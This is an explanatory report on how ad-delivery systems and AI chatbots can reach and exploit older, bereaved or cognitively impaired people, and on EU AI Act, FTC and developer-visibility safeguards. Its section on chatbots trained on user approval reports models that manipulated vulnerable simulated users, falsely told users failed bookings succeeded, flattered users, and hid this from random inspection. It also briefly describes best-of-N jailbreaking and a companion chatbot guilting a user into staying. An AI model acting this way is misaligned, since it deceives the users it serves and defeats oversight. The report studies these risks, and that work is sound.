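These numbers show that fraudulent offers reached older people on a huge scale, but not that the delivery system picked them out. The scammers may have chosen them. According to *Meta Made $14.3 Million From Facebook Medicare Scam Ads That Hit Seniors*, an article on All About Cookies, which earns commission from the security products it recommends, the scammers used the platform's age filter. If so, the 73% reflects their choice, much as if they had bought Datamasters' list of senior citizens. An honest insurer's advertisement about Medicare would also reach mostly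 people over 65, since they are the people who can enrol. A fair test would compare the audiences for fraudulent and honest advertisements on the same subject.

The wording of an advertisement can also select its readers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Grandma got her gun* (2026) found more than 20 pages that had together spent over $3.1 million on Meta advertisements for gun permits, mostly for a national permit that doesn't exist. Some opened with the word "VETERANS", and one featured a grandmother who had obtained her permit online. Veterans are more likely to click on an advertisement that addresses them, and the system learns to show it to more of them, so the advertiser doesn't need to set a filter for veterans. The same could be true of the advertisements for fake government benefits in the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Awash in Deepfake Scam Ads*, which identified 63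 scam advertisers that had spent $49 million on political advertisements, often aimed at seniors.

AI makes this easier because it can write many versions of an advertisement. The County of Santa Clara says Meta's tools can produce thousands, and quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, giving 4,000 as an example. A delivery system can then identify which wording works on which people.

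### Chatbots that learn from approval

A chatbot can learn to single people out in the same way if its developer trains it on users' reactions. Williams, Carroll and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained fairly small language models in settings such as therapy-style conversations and travel booking. Other language models played the users and rated the replies, and training rewarded the replies they rated well.

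The models learned to manipulate and deceive. A booking assistant would claim that a failed reservation had gone through, and a model acting as a therapist would encourage harmful habits that the user wanted to hear defended. In the most relevant experiment, only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation. The model learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and manipulated them, while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. An inspector who read 50 of its conversations at random would have about a 36% chance of seeing none that involved a vulnerable user. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

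A weakness of this experiment is that its users were simulated, so the researchers decided how vulnerable people would react. If real people dislike being manipulated, or complain about it later, training on their feedback would discourage manipulation instead. Later evidence suggests that the concern about training on user feedback is at least partly justified. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that was excessively flattering and agreeable. The company's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for exchanges that might distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their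 own values. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects.

Training on sales results can push a model the same way. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), El and Zou trained models to win over simulated customers. In the sales test, a 6.3% increase in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing, even though the models had been instructed to stay truthful.

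None of this later work found a deployed chatbot treating vulnerable users differently from others, as the models in the 2024 experiment did. GPT-4o, for instance, flattered everybody. But a deployed chatbot could learn to single out vulnerable users, because some real users reward replies that are bad for them, and a model can often infer from a conversation what sort of person is using it. A developer's customer could cause this by accident, without the developer's help, by running a sales chatbot and keeping whichever version sells most.

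### Whether this counts as targeting

Delivery software can send scams to vulnerable people without anyone having them in mind. It contains no category labelled "bereaved", and the process that sends prize scams to a confused man also sends ski advertisements to skiers. One could argue that this isn't targeting, and that the fraudster is to blame for the fraud while the rest is ordinary personalisation.

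But a woman who develops dementia may begin to click on offers of free money, and within weeks her screen may fill with them. If she hadn't become ill, she would have gone on seeing advertisements for garden chairs. The system has reacted to her illness, through its effect on her clicks, by sending her more of what the illness makes dangerous. That seems close enough to targeting to be called targeting, even though no person targeted her. A skier who learns why she was shown skis will probably not mind, but this woman would have reason to, because the advertisement deceived her into clicking.

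Targeting can also become intentional later, since a platform's employees may not know at first what the software has found. Once they have written down that people who click on scams see more scams, the company's position begins to resemble that of Epsilon, whose employees knew who was answering the letters. The positions still differ, because Epsilon's unit sold lists to clients it knew to be fraudulent, while Meta's documents also record efforts to reduce fraud. But a company that knows about the pattern can change what the system learns from. For example, it could erase the clicks on any advertisement it later removes as a scam, so that the system no longer uses them to infer users' interests. The advertisements that Meta removed in the Medicare study had already collected 72 million views.

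Researchers outside the platforms have found ways to separate the effects of the software from those of the advertiser's choices. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought job advertisements on Facebook and gave them all the same open audience. The advertisements for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for lumber jobs reached one that was 90% male. Because the targeting was the same, the difference came from the delivery system and its predictions about who would respond.

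*Problematic Advertising and its Disparate Exposure on Facebook* (Ali, Goetzen and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 32,000 advertisements collected over three months from the feeds of 132 volunteers. Older people and members of minority groups were especially likely to see problematic ones, a category that included scams and clickbait. In 22% of the problematic cases the advertiser had set no specific audience, so the researchers concluded that the platform's software was partly responsible. The panel was small, but this is better evidence than the Medicare study that a system can find a vulnerable group by itself.

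Both studies cover only age, sex and race. To learn whether delivery systems find people with dementia, researchers would need volunteers with existing cognitive test results, such as the older people in the Rush studies, and a record of the advertisements each one saw. They could then compare the advertisements seen by volunteers of the same age with and without impairment. The recently bereaved would be easier to study, because researchers could compare the advertisements the same person saw before and after the death.

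Such a comparison still could not prove that the learning caused the difference, because people with dementia may spend more hours on Facebook or follow pages that attract fraudsters. In the clearest test, the platform would pick some users at random, stop its models learning from their clicks on suspected scams, and compare how many scams they and other users saw afterwards. Platforms routinely run experiments like this to measure revenue. Outsiders can't, because only the platform controls what its models learn from.

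## When selling to vulnerable people becomes exploitation

Singling out vulnerable people can be acceptable. A charity, for example, has to find the bereaved before it can offer them a free grief group. A sender *reaches* a widow when his letter arrives. He *persuades* her if his reasons or appeals to her feelings lead her to make a choice she would not otherwise have made. He *exploits* her if he uses a weakness in her judgement to get her to make a choice that harms her. A salesman who explains an annuity and answers a widow's questions is persuading her, but he is exploiting her if he gets the contract out because he notices she has asked the same question three times.

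Some philosophers define exploitation broadly. Alan Wertheimer argued that one person can exploit another through a deal that leaves both better off, such as a rescue at an outrageous price. On this view, selling a widow an overpriced annuity could exploit her even if she would otherwise have left the money in a drawer. The main EU and US rules are narrower, and a seller generally breaks them only by misleading people or by causing or risking harm.

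### The EU ban

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025, prohibits AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation". The ban applies only if the system also has the objective or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Both developers and customers can break the ban. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each condition, although only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

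Age covers older people as well as children. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that sends older people deceptive personalised offers or scams, taking advantage of their reduced cognitive capacity. It adds that this capacity can decline without dementia. Dementia fits the Act's definition of disability, which includes long-term mental and intellectual impairments, so a 50-year-old with early Alzheimer's has the same protection as an 85-year-old.

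Bereaved and lonely people have a weaker claim. A "specific social or economic situation" means a legal status or membership of a disadvantaged group, such as people in extreme poverty. The situation can be temporary, as unemployment and heavy debt often are. But the Commission excludes "grievances or loneliness" because anyone can experience them. "Grievances" normally means complaints and may be a mistake for "grief", but the Commission's reasoning would exclude grief either way.

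This leaves a gap even for older widows, because the weakness must result from one of the grounds listed in Article 5(1)(b). If a mentally sharp woman of 78 can't think clearly in the month after her husband's death, the cause is grief, not age, so someone who takes advantage of her may fall outside the article. A lawyer could argue that losing her husband's pension and falling into debt put her in a specific economic situation, or that prolonged grief disorder counts as a disability. Neither argument is settled law.

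The ban in Article 5(1)(a) might also help her. It covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, whoever the victim is, and the Commission accepts that it may apply to the exploitation of loneliness. But an enforcer would have to identify the technique and show that it appreciably impaired the victim's ability to make an informed decision. Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require proof of that impairment, because the Commission assumes the listed vulnerabilities have already reduced people's ability to protect themselves.

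Under the guidelines, exploitation means making harmful use of a vulnerability, and it doesn't require intent. An AI system that treats poor people worse because of skewed training data does not automatically exploit them. But the Commission would treat a company as exploiting them if the company knew its system was discriminating unlawfully and was likely to cause serious harm, and did nothing to correct it. The same reasoning could apply to a platform that knows its advertising software shows more scams to people who click on them and does nothing about it.

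Material distortion is more than a minor influence. The system must lead people, or be capable of leading them, to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. Enforcers normally consider the average member of the affected group, but the Commission allows them to consider individuals when an AI system tailors its messages. They might need to do so for the fifty versions of the grief letter, since wording that moves one widow may not affect another.

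The last condition is significant harm, which can be financial, physical or psychological. The Commission sets no minimum sum. Enforcers should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. One of the Commission's examples is an AI system that targets older people with unnecessary insurance, expensive medical treatments or deceptive investments. Victims may lose savings, fall into debt and suffer distress.

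The law is less clear when many people each lose a little. The Commission treats the number of victims as relevant but wants the effect on each individual to be significant. *Forbudt brug af AI* ("Prohibited use of AI"), a short guide for businesses from Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, takes a looser view, under which harm can be serious either for one person or because it affects many. The Danish reading would make it easier to punish an AI-run campaign like the prize letters sent to Epsilon's lists.

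### Where persuasion stops

Ordinary advertising is not in itself exploitation. The Commission says persuaders are open about what they are doing, give accurate information and leave people able to weigh it, while manipulators usually work covertly and for their own benefit. For example, a system is manipulative if it secretly infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. But a bank may use a client's age in a lending system designed to protect older people, as long as it follows the other laws on lending and discrimination.

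Using a death notice to time a sales letter to a widow resembles secretly reading her emotions, except that the information is public. She can't tell from a warm letter why it came that week. The letter would be more honest, though probably less effective, if the sender began by naming the newspaper where they had read of her husband's death.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the threshold for both bans as high and some of their conditions as highly subjective. An older law, the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, may do more for the bereaved. Under the directive, courts deciding whether a seller has used undue influence must consider whether the seller knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the buyer's judgement. A recent death in the family could qualify, whatever the buyer's age. The directive applies with or without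 AI and, as the Commission points out, does not require significant harm. It is also close to the rule on conduct that the evidence on vulnerability seemed to support.

### Enforcement so far

A company that breaks Article 5 of the EU AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But regulators have had little time to use this power. The European Commission's first review of the prohibitions, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), says the enforcement rules would apply only from August 2, 2026. The Portuguese government's digitalGOV summary from June, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), says practical experience is lacking because no breaches have been reported.

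In the same review, the Commission accepted that both bans might cover AI systems intended to facilitate scams, if the financial harm is significant and the AI plausibly caused it. It plans to watch how national authorities interpret "significant". It also put AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner) on a list for close monitoring.

National inspections have begun. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) reports that the Danish agency has completed its first checks for prohibited AI practices, including in telemarketing. Inspecting that industry is sensible, given how much money the oldest people lose over the phone. But the Act prohibits several other practices too, so the choice of industry doesn't mean that the agency suspected anyone of exploiting older people. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*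 (2026) presents incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, not sales to consumers, as the first real test of the Act's enforcement.

According to the law firm Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), an amending regulation published in July added two prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from December 2, 2026. They cover AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. They do not change how Article 5 treats grieving and lonely people.

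### Deception and unfairness in US law

The FTC has no special rule against using AI to exploit people's vulnerabilities. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on deceptive and unfair practices.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller meant to deceive or that anyone lost money. When a seller targets a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand the message. The statement's example is a supposed cure marketed to terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims.

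The seller's choice of list therefore affects how easily the FTC can win. If a company writes to the people on Datamasters' "Alzheimer's" list, the agency can argue that the letter must be clear to someone with Alzheimer's. If the company writes to everyone over 75, the reasonable member of the group is an older person with sound judgement, and a letter that confuses only readers with dementia may be lawful. A seller who lets advertising software choose the audience has not targeted any particular group. The policy statement also covers practices that mainly affect one group, but the FTC would need evidence of who saw the advertisement.

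Under a test that Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it meets three conditions. It must cause substantial injury to consumers or be likely to, consumers must not be reasonably able to avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh it. A practice can meet this test even if everything the seller says is true. Impaired judgement matters most to the second condition, because a person who forgets signing a contract cannot protect herself as most buyers can, by reading it, asking a friend or cancelling.

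The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness recognises that sellers can exert undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. It also accepts that small losses to many people can add up to substantial injury. For something like the prize letters, this makes the US test easier to meet than the European Commission's version of significant harm. But emotional harm alone does not ordinarily make a practice unfair under the US test, whereas the EU bans cover serious psychological harm.

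Three cases in the FTC's December 2025 report give an idea of how the agency uses these powers when the buyers are older.

| Company or product | Conduct the FTC alleged | Remedy | Role of vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers Clearing House | Making people think that they had to buy products to enter a sweepstake, or that buying improved their chances | More than $18 million in refunds to 281,274 people | The FTC alleged that the company misled older and lower-income people |
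| Gravity Defyer | Claiming without good evidence that its shoes relieve pain | A $175,000 penalty for the owner and a ban on unsupported health claims | The FTC alleged that the company targeted older people with arthritis and other conditions |
| Prevagen | Claiming without good evidence that a supplement improves memory | A court order against the memory claims, which the marketers appealed | Present in the market for the product, since some claims concerned memory loss with age |

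Vulnerability appears in all three cases, but in each the FTC argued that the company had made false, misleading or unsupported claims. The same claims could have misled a healthy man of 40. The FTC acknowledges that it generally doesn't know the ages of the people affected by a case. Focusing on the claims lets the agency act without examining anyone's medical history, but it also makes these cases a poor guide to what a truthful seller may do to a confused buyer.

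The remedies also have limits. In 2021 the Supreme Court stopped the FTC from obtaining refunds under the provision it had long used, so it now depends on other laws or on state attorneys general to get them. Cases can also take years. The FTC and New York sued the marketers of Prevagen, a supplement sold to older people worried about their memory, in January 2017, and the court issued its order in November 2024.

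### Five senders

The table gives the likely results for the three senders who asked for letters to recently widowed homeowners over 75, and for two harder cases, assuming that each uses AI and that both EU and US law could apply.

| Sender | EU Article 5(1)(b) | US deception | US unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity with free grief groups | No | No | No |
| Inheritance fraudster | Yes, if the AI helped to cause the loss | Yes | Yes |
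| Annuity seller | Possibly, if he exploits a decline due to age | Only if he misleads the buyer | Possibly |
| Funeral plan advertised to the newly widowed | Probably not for grief alone | Only if the advertisement misleads | Probably not, if buyers can easily cancel |
| AI companion sold to isolated people | Not for loneliness alone | Only if the company or chatbot misleads users | Possibly, if users lose a lot of money |

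Like the other two letter-writers, the charity selects people because they are grieving, but its free groups are unlikely to harm them. The case would be different if a group leader urged a widow to leave her house to the charity, because it would then be asking for something valuable from someone it had chosen when she was at her weakest.

The fraudster's letter is a crime, and it is deceptive because there is no inheritance and a newly bereaved person might reasonably believe that a relative had left one. The difficulty under the AI Act is showing that the AI system contributed to the loss. The connection is strong if the model invented the inheritance and answered the widow's doubts. But if it wrote only the condolences and the fraudster added the request for a fee himself, he could argue that his own sentence caused the loss. Fraud law would still apply to him, but the distinction matters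 to a developer that wants to know whether its model was part of a prohibited practice.

The annuity seller's case depends on facts that the letter doesn't contain. Suppose a widow of 78 puts $250,000 of her $300,000 savings into an annuity that charges 8% for withdrawal in the first year. Withdrawing it that year would cost her $20,000. If the seller hid the charge, he deceived her. If he explained it and she understood, he probably persuaded her lawfully, even if her children think she made a mistake. If he explained it but could see that she wasn't following, the deception test may not help her, but the unfairness test might. Article 5(1)(b) might also help if her difficulty came from age-related decline and an AI system had exploited it. If she had put in only $10,000, the charge would be $800, and significant harm would be much harder to show.

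A right to cancel also affects whether a buyer can reasonably avoid the loss. US states commonly let buyers cancel an annuity within a set period, often between 10 and 30 days. Someone who signs in a bad week can use that time to show the contract to her son, change her mind and avoid the loss. The period does little for a woman with dementia, or for one whose grief outlasts it. A state insurance regulator would usually deal with the seller, because federal law restricts the FTC's power over insurance that the states regulate. Most states also require the seller to recommend an annuity only if it is in the buyer's best interest. That rule protects the buyer better than either FTC test when everything the seller told her was true.

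A funeral plan lets people pay for their own funeral in advance. There is a fair argument for offering one to the newly widowed, who have just learned what a funeral costs and may want to spare their children the bill. They may know more about the product than at any other time in their lives. But they may also buy out of guilt or fear, particularly if the seller's advertisement implies that a loving parent would already have paid. The most important facts are whether the plan covers what someone reading the advertisement would expect, whether the buyer can get her money back, and whether the seller invented a deadline. Advertising a plan as "everything taken care of" is probably deceptive if it excludes the burial plot.

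If the advertisement is accurate and the plan is easy to cancel, the FTC would have little to object to, and grief alone would not bring the case under Article 5(1)(b). The 2005 directive could still apply if the seller knew of the death and used it to press for a sale. British regulators avoided some of these questions in 2022 by banning cold calls that sell funeral plans. The ban is easy to enforce because nobody has to prove that a widow was too upset to decide. It is also crude, because it stops helpful calls as well as cruel ones and doesn't cover letters or advertisements.

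An AI companion talks to the recipient itself, so its part in any harm is easier to trace than with a letter. The Commission gives two examples. Neither ban applies to a companion whose humanlike design makes users more engaged, if it doesn't otherwise manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or an unhealthy attachment. But a companion that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, and may contribute to suicidal behaviour, could fall under Article 5(1)(a). Both might be advertised with the same promise of a friend who is always there.

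Suppose a lonely man tells a companion chatbot that he is cancelling his subscription because his sister is coming to live with him. One chatbot might wish him well. Another might tell him that it will suffer without him, warn him that his sister will soon tire of him, and offer him a year at half price. The second is using his loneliness to keep him as a customer, and is undermining the relationship that might relieve it. If he also has dementia, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU AI Act could apply, because it covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to disability. A notice that he is talking to a machine might not protect him, because he may forget it within minutes.

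The FTC could act if the chatbot claimed to be human, or if the company advertised it as a proven treatment for loneliness without evidence, much as Prevagen's marketers did with their claims about memory. Unfairness would be harder to establish. A pensioner who spends $400 a month on virtual gifts may have suffered a substantial injury, but a man who pays $10 a month and stops seeing his sister has lost very little money. The EU could treat the damage to his mental health as significant harm, while the FTC would ordinarily need more than emotional harm.

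## What an AI developer can see of the people its customers reach

A court deciding whether someone exploited a widow would want to know how he found her, what he noticed about her, what he told her and what she lost. An AI developer may have one of those facts or nearly all of them, depending on how its customer accesses the model.

Customers commonly use a model through one of five routes. They can type into the developer's own chat app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude. They can build a service on the developer's *application programming interface* (API), which lets their software send text to the model and receive answers. Some organisations use the API under a *zero data retention* contract, in which the developer promises not to keep the text. A cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft may run the model and rent it out. Anyone can also run an open-weight model on their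 own machines.

A developer that runs a model on its own computers processes every word the model reads or writes, so a filter can check the text at that moment. Account-level detection compares requests over time, so it works only if somebody has kept the earlier text or notes about it. People can check a doubtful case only if the contract lets them read the text.

The table shows what the developer receives by each route under OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms in late 2026. The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions a customer gives the model before any conversation begins.

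| | Developer's own app | Service built on the API | API with zero retention | Model run by a cloud company | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes, the developer writes it | Yes | Only while answering | No | No |
| Text | Yes | Yes | Only while answering | No | No |
| Recipient list | If the user pastes it in | If the customer sends it | If sent, while answering | No | No |
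| Channel | Yes if the user is the recipient, otherwise if mentioned | If the prompts reveal it | If the prompts reveal it, while answering | No | No |
| Recipient's replies | Yes if the user is the recipient, otherwise if pasted in | Yes for a chatbot, rarely for letters | For a chatbot, while answering | No | No |
| Result | If the user mentions it | If somebody mentions it | If mentioned, while answering | No | No |
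| Text OpenAI keeps | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Usually up to 30 days | None | None | None |
| Text Anthropic keeps | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days (2 years if flagged) | At least 30 days for its most capable models (2 years if flagged) | None unless flagged | None | None |

### The app and the API

An AI developer sees everything users type into its own app. If a widow writes about her grief there, the developer has her own account of it. When a fraudster uses the app to target her, the developer sees only what he says about her and any replies of hers that he pastes in to ask how to answer them. A romance scammer, who has to answer messages for months, is more likely to paste in replies than a fraudster who mails a single letter.

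When a user deletes a chat, the developer may take up to 30 days to erase it, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* Anthropic keeps chats for up to two years if its safety software has flagged them, and keeps the software's scores for up to seven. ChatGPT offers temporary chats that leave no history, but OpenAI may keep a copy for 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*.

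A business that sends letters in bulk would more likely use the API. It would ask the model for a template with a blank for the name, and mailing software would fill in the names. In the example of the recently widowed homeowners, the developer sees 50 versions of a letter. The developer can't tell whether the customer posted 50 copies or 50,000, or whether the addresses came from a charity's sign-up sheet or a data broker.

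A developer can see much more when its customer runs a chatbot, because the developer receives the recipient's side of every conversation, along with the system prompt. For example, a system prompt might tell the model to act as a warm friend to people over 70 who live alone, and to steer each conversation towards a $400 package of virtual gifts. That instruction shows the developer the intended recipients, the product and the sales method, which might otherwise take hundreds of conversations to work out.

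The developer doesn't know who the recipients are. OpenAI recommends that customers attach a stable code to each user's requests, made by scrambling an email address or account number, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole service. The codes are optional, and OpenAI says it currently uses them to restrict suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. Anthropic's *User Profiles*, a feature still in testing, lets a customer register a user's country, account status and scrambled email address, none of which Anthropic verifies. Such a code would let the developer link a lonely man's conversations with a companion chatbot over several weeks without learning his name, but in a letter-writing tool it would identify only the copywriter, not the people who receive the letters.

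By default, OpenAI keeps API prompts and answers in its abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. It can keep them longer if the law requires it or if reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. For the six models listed in its *Covered Models*, including Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic keeps text for at least 30 days. For its other models, it keeps no conversation content by default, according to its *API and data retention*, although some features store data and it can keep flagged text for up to two years.

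Keeping requests for thirty days would cover both requests from a fraudster who asks for a condolence letter and returns a week later for help persuading a doubtful widow, but only a small part of a six-month romance scam. It is also too short for most investigations that start with a victim. If a daughter discovers in April that her mother paid a false inheritance fee in January, and manages to trace the scam letter to a particular model, the developer will probably have deleted the request unless its software flagged it at the time.

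### Cloud companies

When a cloud company runs the model, that company, rather than the developer, sees how customers use it. Microsoft states that OpenAI has no access to the prompts customers send to the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts, or to the models' answers. Microsoft's software looks for recurring signs of abuse, and Microsoft employees may read samples that it flags. Customers can apply to have human review and the storage of prompts and answers turned off, but automated checks may continue.

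Amazon has a similar arrangement for Bedrock, the service through which its cloud division, AWS, rents out models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes keeping flagged traffic to most OpenAI models, and all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days. Amazon doesn't share this traffic with the developers. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to the Fable models, but Amazon's staff carry it out, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Bedrock's old "provider_data_share" setting no longer shares any data with the provider.

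Amazon applies no such retention to many other models. For Claude Opus 4.8, for example, it keeps no text for review, whatever retention setting the customer chooses. A customer who buys directly from Anthropic has to ask its sales team for zero retention. The same customer can use Opus 4.8 through Bedrock to write condolence letters without either company keeping the text, though Amazon may still run automatic checks.

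The product names make it hard to tell which company can see how a customer uses a model. Anthropic handles the data on "Claude Platform on AWS", while Amazon handles it on Bedrock. Two customers can therefore use the same Claude model through Amazon, but Anthropic can see only one customer's use. Google also offers both kinds of access.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, its contractual rules on what its models may be used for, forbids deceptive or abusive practices that exploit people, including on the grounds listed in the EU's AI Act. The policy also covers customers who rent Claude from a cloud company, but Anthropic depends on Amazon to notice breaches on Amazon's Bedrock service. Amazon has to judge those breaches without knowing what the same customer may have done on Anthropic's own API.

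### Contracts under which the developer keeps no text

Banks, hospitals and law firms often can't let another company store their clients' information, so developers offer them contracts with zero data retention. This removes most of the data that account-level detection needs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explained that the company's existing checks under these contracts assessed each interaction separately, so they could miss a fraud spread over several harmless-looking requests.

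Anthropic has kept the results of its safety checks even under zero-retention contracts, so it could know that an account had set off a dozen fraud warnings without having the messages that caused them. It can also keep the flagged messages. But if every request in a pattern looked innocent, none would set off a warning.

In August 2026 OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing to deal with this problem. Software compares related interactions over time, while the text stays on the customer's infrastructure or is encrypted with keys the customer holds. If the software finds a risk, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity but can't read the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had begun requiring business customers to accept 30-day data retention to use its strongest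 models.

The next month Anthropic announced a similar system. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes software that analyses a rolling window of traffic, which can stay in the customer's cloud account. The important difference from OpenAI's system is that Anthropic sends the warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

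This makes sense if the customer is a bank and the danger is a stolen password or a dishonest employee. If the customer itself is preying on people, the warning goes to the company doing the harm. An ordinary fraudster probably couldn't get such a contract, because Anthropic designed the system with large companies and decides who is eligible. But Epsilon was a large company too, and at KBM a warning might as easily have reached the general manager who wanted the sale as the controller who objected to it.

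OpenAI can act on its more limited warning, but it would have trouble telling a predator from a charity when the warning gives only a category and severity. It also reserves the right to end zero retention for a customer if reasonably necessary to investigate severe risks, and its staff could then read flagged text. It must first tell the customer in writing, which would give a fraudster time to leave.

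Neither company built these systems mainly to protect widows. Anthropic mentions fraud among the misuse it has seen, but the serious signals it lists for the new system are attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and evidence of stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies keeping text by citing espionage, data extortion and *best-of-N jailbreaking*, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different requests, hoping the model will answer one. Software that compares requests over time could also look for inheritance scams if someone designed it to.

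A customer who runs an open-weight model privately needs no zero-retention contract. Some cloud companies also host these models, but that doesn't necessarily restore oversight. For example, Amazon exempts OpenAI's open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, from the retention it applies to OpenAI's other models.

### Why nobody sees the whole scheme

The wording is often the least suspicious part of a fraud. In the case of the widow who receives the false inheritance letter, the developer sees only a polite letter about loss. The data broker, by contrast, knows that its client asked for people who had lost a spouse within six months. The phone company knows that she rang the number on the letter and talked for 50 minutes. Her bank sees her send $5,000 to a new account, and later hears from her daughter. If the fraudster had advertised instead, the advertising platform would know which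 version she clicked and how many similar offers she had seen.

These companies have little reason to combine their records, since each can do its job without the others, and privacy law and contracts limit what they may share. Their records also share no reference number. The bank's complaint file lists the account that received the money, but nothing in an ordinary letter identifies the AI account used to write it. A developer that received the complaint would first have to work out whether its model was involved.

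Epsilon was easier to prosecute because it held so much of the evidence itself. A developer that had supplied only the wording of the prize letters might have found their promises suspicious, but it couldn't have known that the same people kept paying.

### When the model is connected to the customer database

An *AI agent* is a model that works through a task in several steps, using other software. Many agents connect to that software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for letting a model request data or actions from another program. HubSpot, whose software stores businesses' customer records, released a connector for ChatGPT in June 2025 that could search contacts and sales. In October 2025, Google released one for Google Ads that could at first read campaign data but not change campaigns. Klaviyo, an email marketing company, offers one that lets a model look up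 customer profiles and draft campaigns.

These connections can bring the scattered records together. Suppose the annuity seller links an agent to his customer database and his email marketing account. He tells it to find widows over 75 who opened his last message but didn't book a meeting, and to write to them again. The agent searches the database, and the matching records come back as text for the model to read. It writes the emails and passes them to the marketing software. A week later it fetches a report of who replied or booked, and adjusts the next message.

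If the developer runs the model, all of that text passes through its computers. It can then see the recipient list and the channel as well as the wording, along with some of the results and what the seller does with them. If a seller repeatedly asks the agent to favour people who forgot their previous appointment, that suggests the seller is targeting people with memory problems, which a condolence letter alone wouldn't show. But the developer still can't see whether a buyer understood the annuity, or whether her son complained to the bank.

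The seller can limit what the developer sees. His own software could run the search and send the emails, and return only the number of people found, 412, to the model. The search that the model wrote would still show how he selected them. To hide that too, he would have to prepare the list of recipients beforehand under a neutral name such as "List 14", and the developer would again see little more than the letter.

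How long the record lasts depends on whose computers run the agent. Anthropic excludes its MCP connector from zero retention. It keeps session transcripts from Managed Agents, which run on its service, until the customer deletes them. OpenAI has similar terms for the working data of agents it hosts, and its zero-retention option doesn't cover that data either. In the ChatGPT app, information drawn from a connected service stays with the conversation until the user deletes it, even after the user disconnects the service. Customers can avoid much of this storage by running the agent and its tools on their own systems.

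A hosted agent can leave the developer with a better record of predatory selling than any other way of using its models for mailings. That record also contains the names and circumstances of people who have never dealt with the developer. Anthropic's usage policy makes customers responsible for what their agents do through connected systems, so a seller can't blame the agent for choosing the recipients, but someone still has to notice the breach.

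### Recognising grief in ChatGPT

Developers can see much more when vulnerable people use their apps directly. OpenAI shows advertisements in ChatGPT, but its *Ad policies*, updated on November 20, 2026, exclude them from conversations that reveal vulnerabilities such as grief, loneliness, coercion and serious financial hardship. The policy also excludes them from conversations that show unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, such as an exclusive attachment to it or its use in place of human support. The same applies to conversations that reveal a sensitive health condition, presumably including dementia, in the user, a relative or a close friend.

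To keep this promise, OpenAI has to recognise these conversations before it places an advertisement. Under its safeguards, whether an advertisement can appear depends on the subject, how central it is, and whether the user has disclosed a sensitive personal situation, so a passing reference doesn't necessarily exclude advertisements. A widow who writes that she hasn't slept since her husband's funeral should see no advertisements beside that conversation, so a company selling funeral plans couldn't reach her there. If she asks for a soup recipe the next morning, she may see advertisements again. OpenAI can follow the policy by judging each conversation separately, so it doesn't need to record which users are bereaved.

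The policy commits OpenAI to looking for these states, but it doesn't show how often the software detects them. Grief is fairly easy to recognise when someone mentions a funeral, but early dementia is much harder, as the research on language showed. If the software wrongly classifies a user as grieving, OpenAI loses only the revenue from an advertisement, and the user probably never notices. A mistake would matter far more if the company used the same judgement to restrict what the user could buy or to contact their family.

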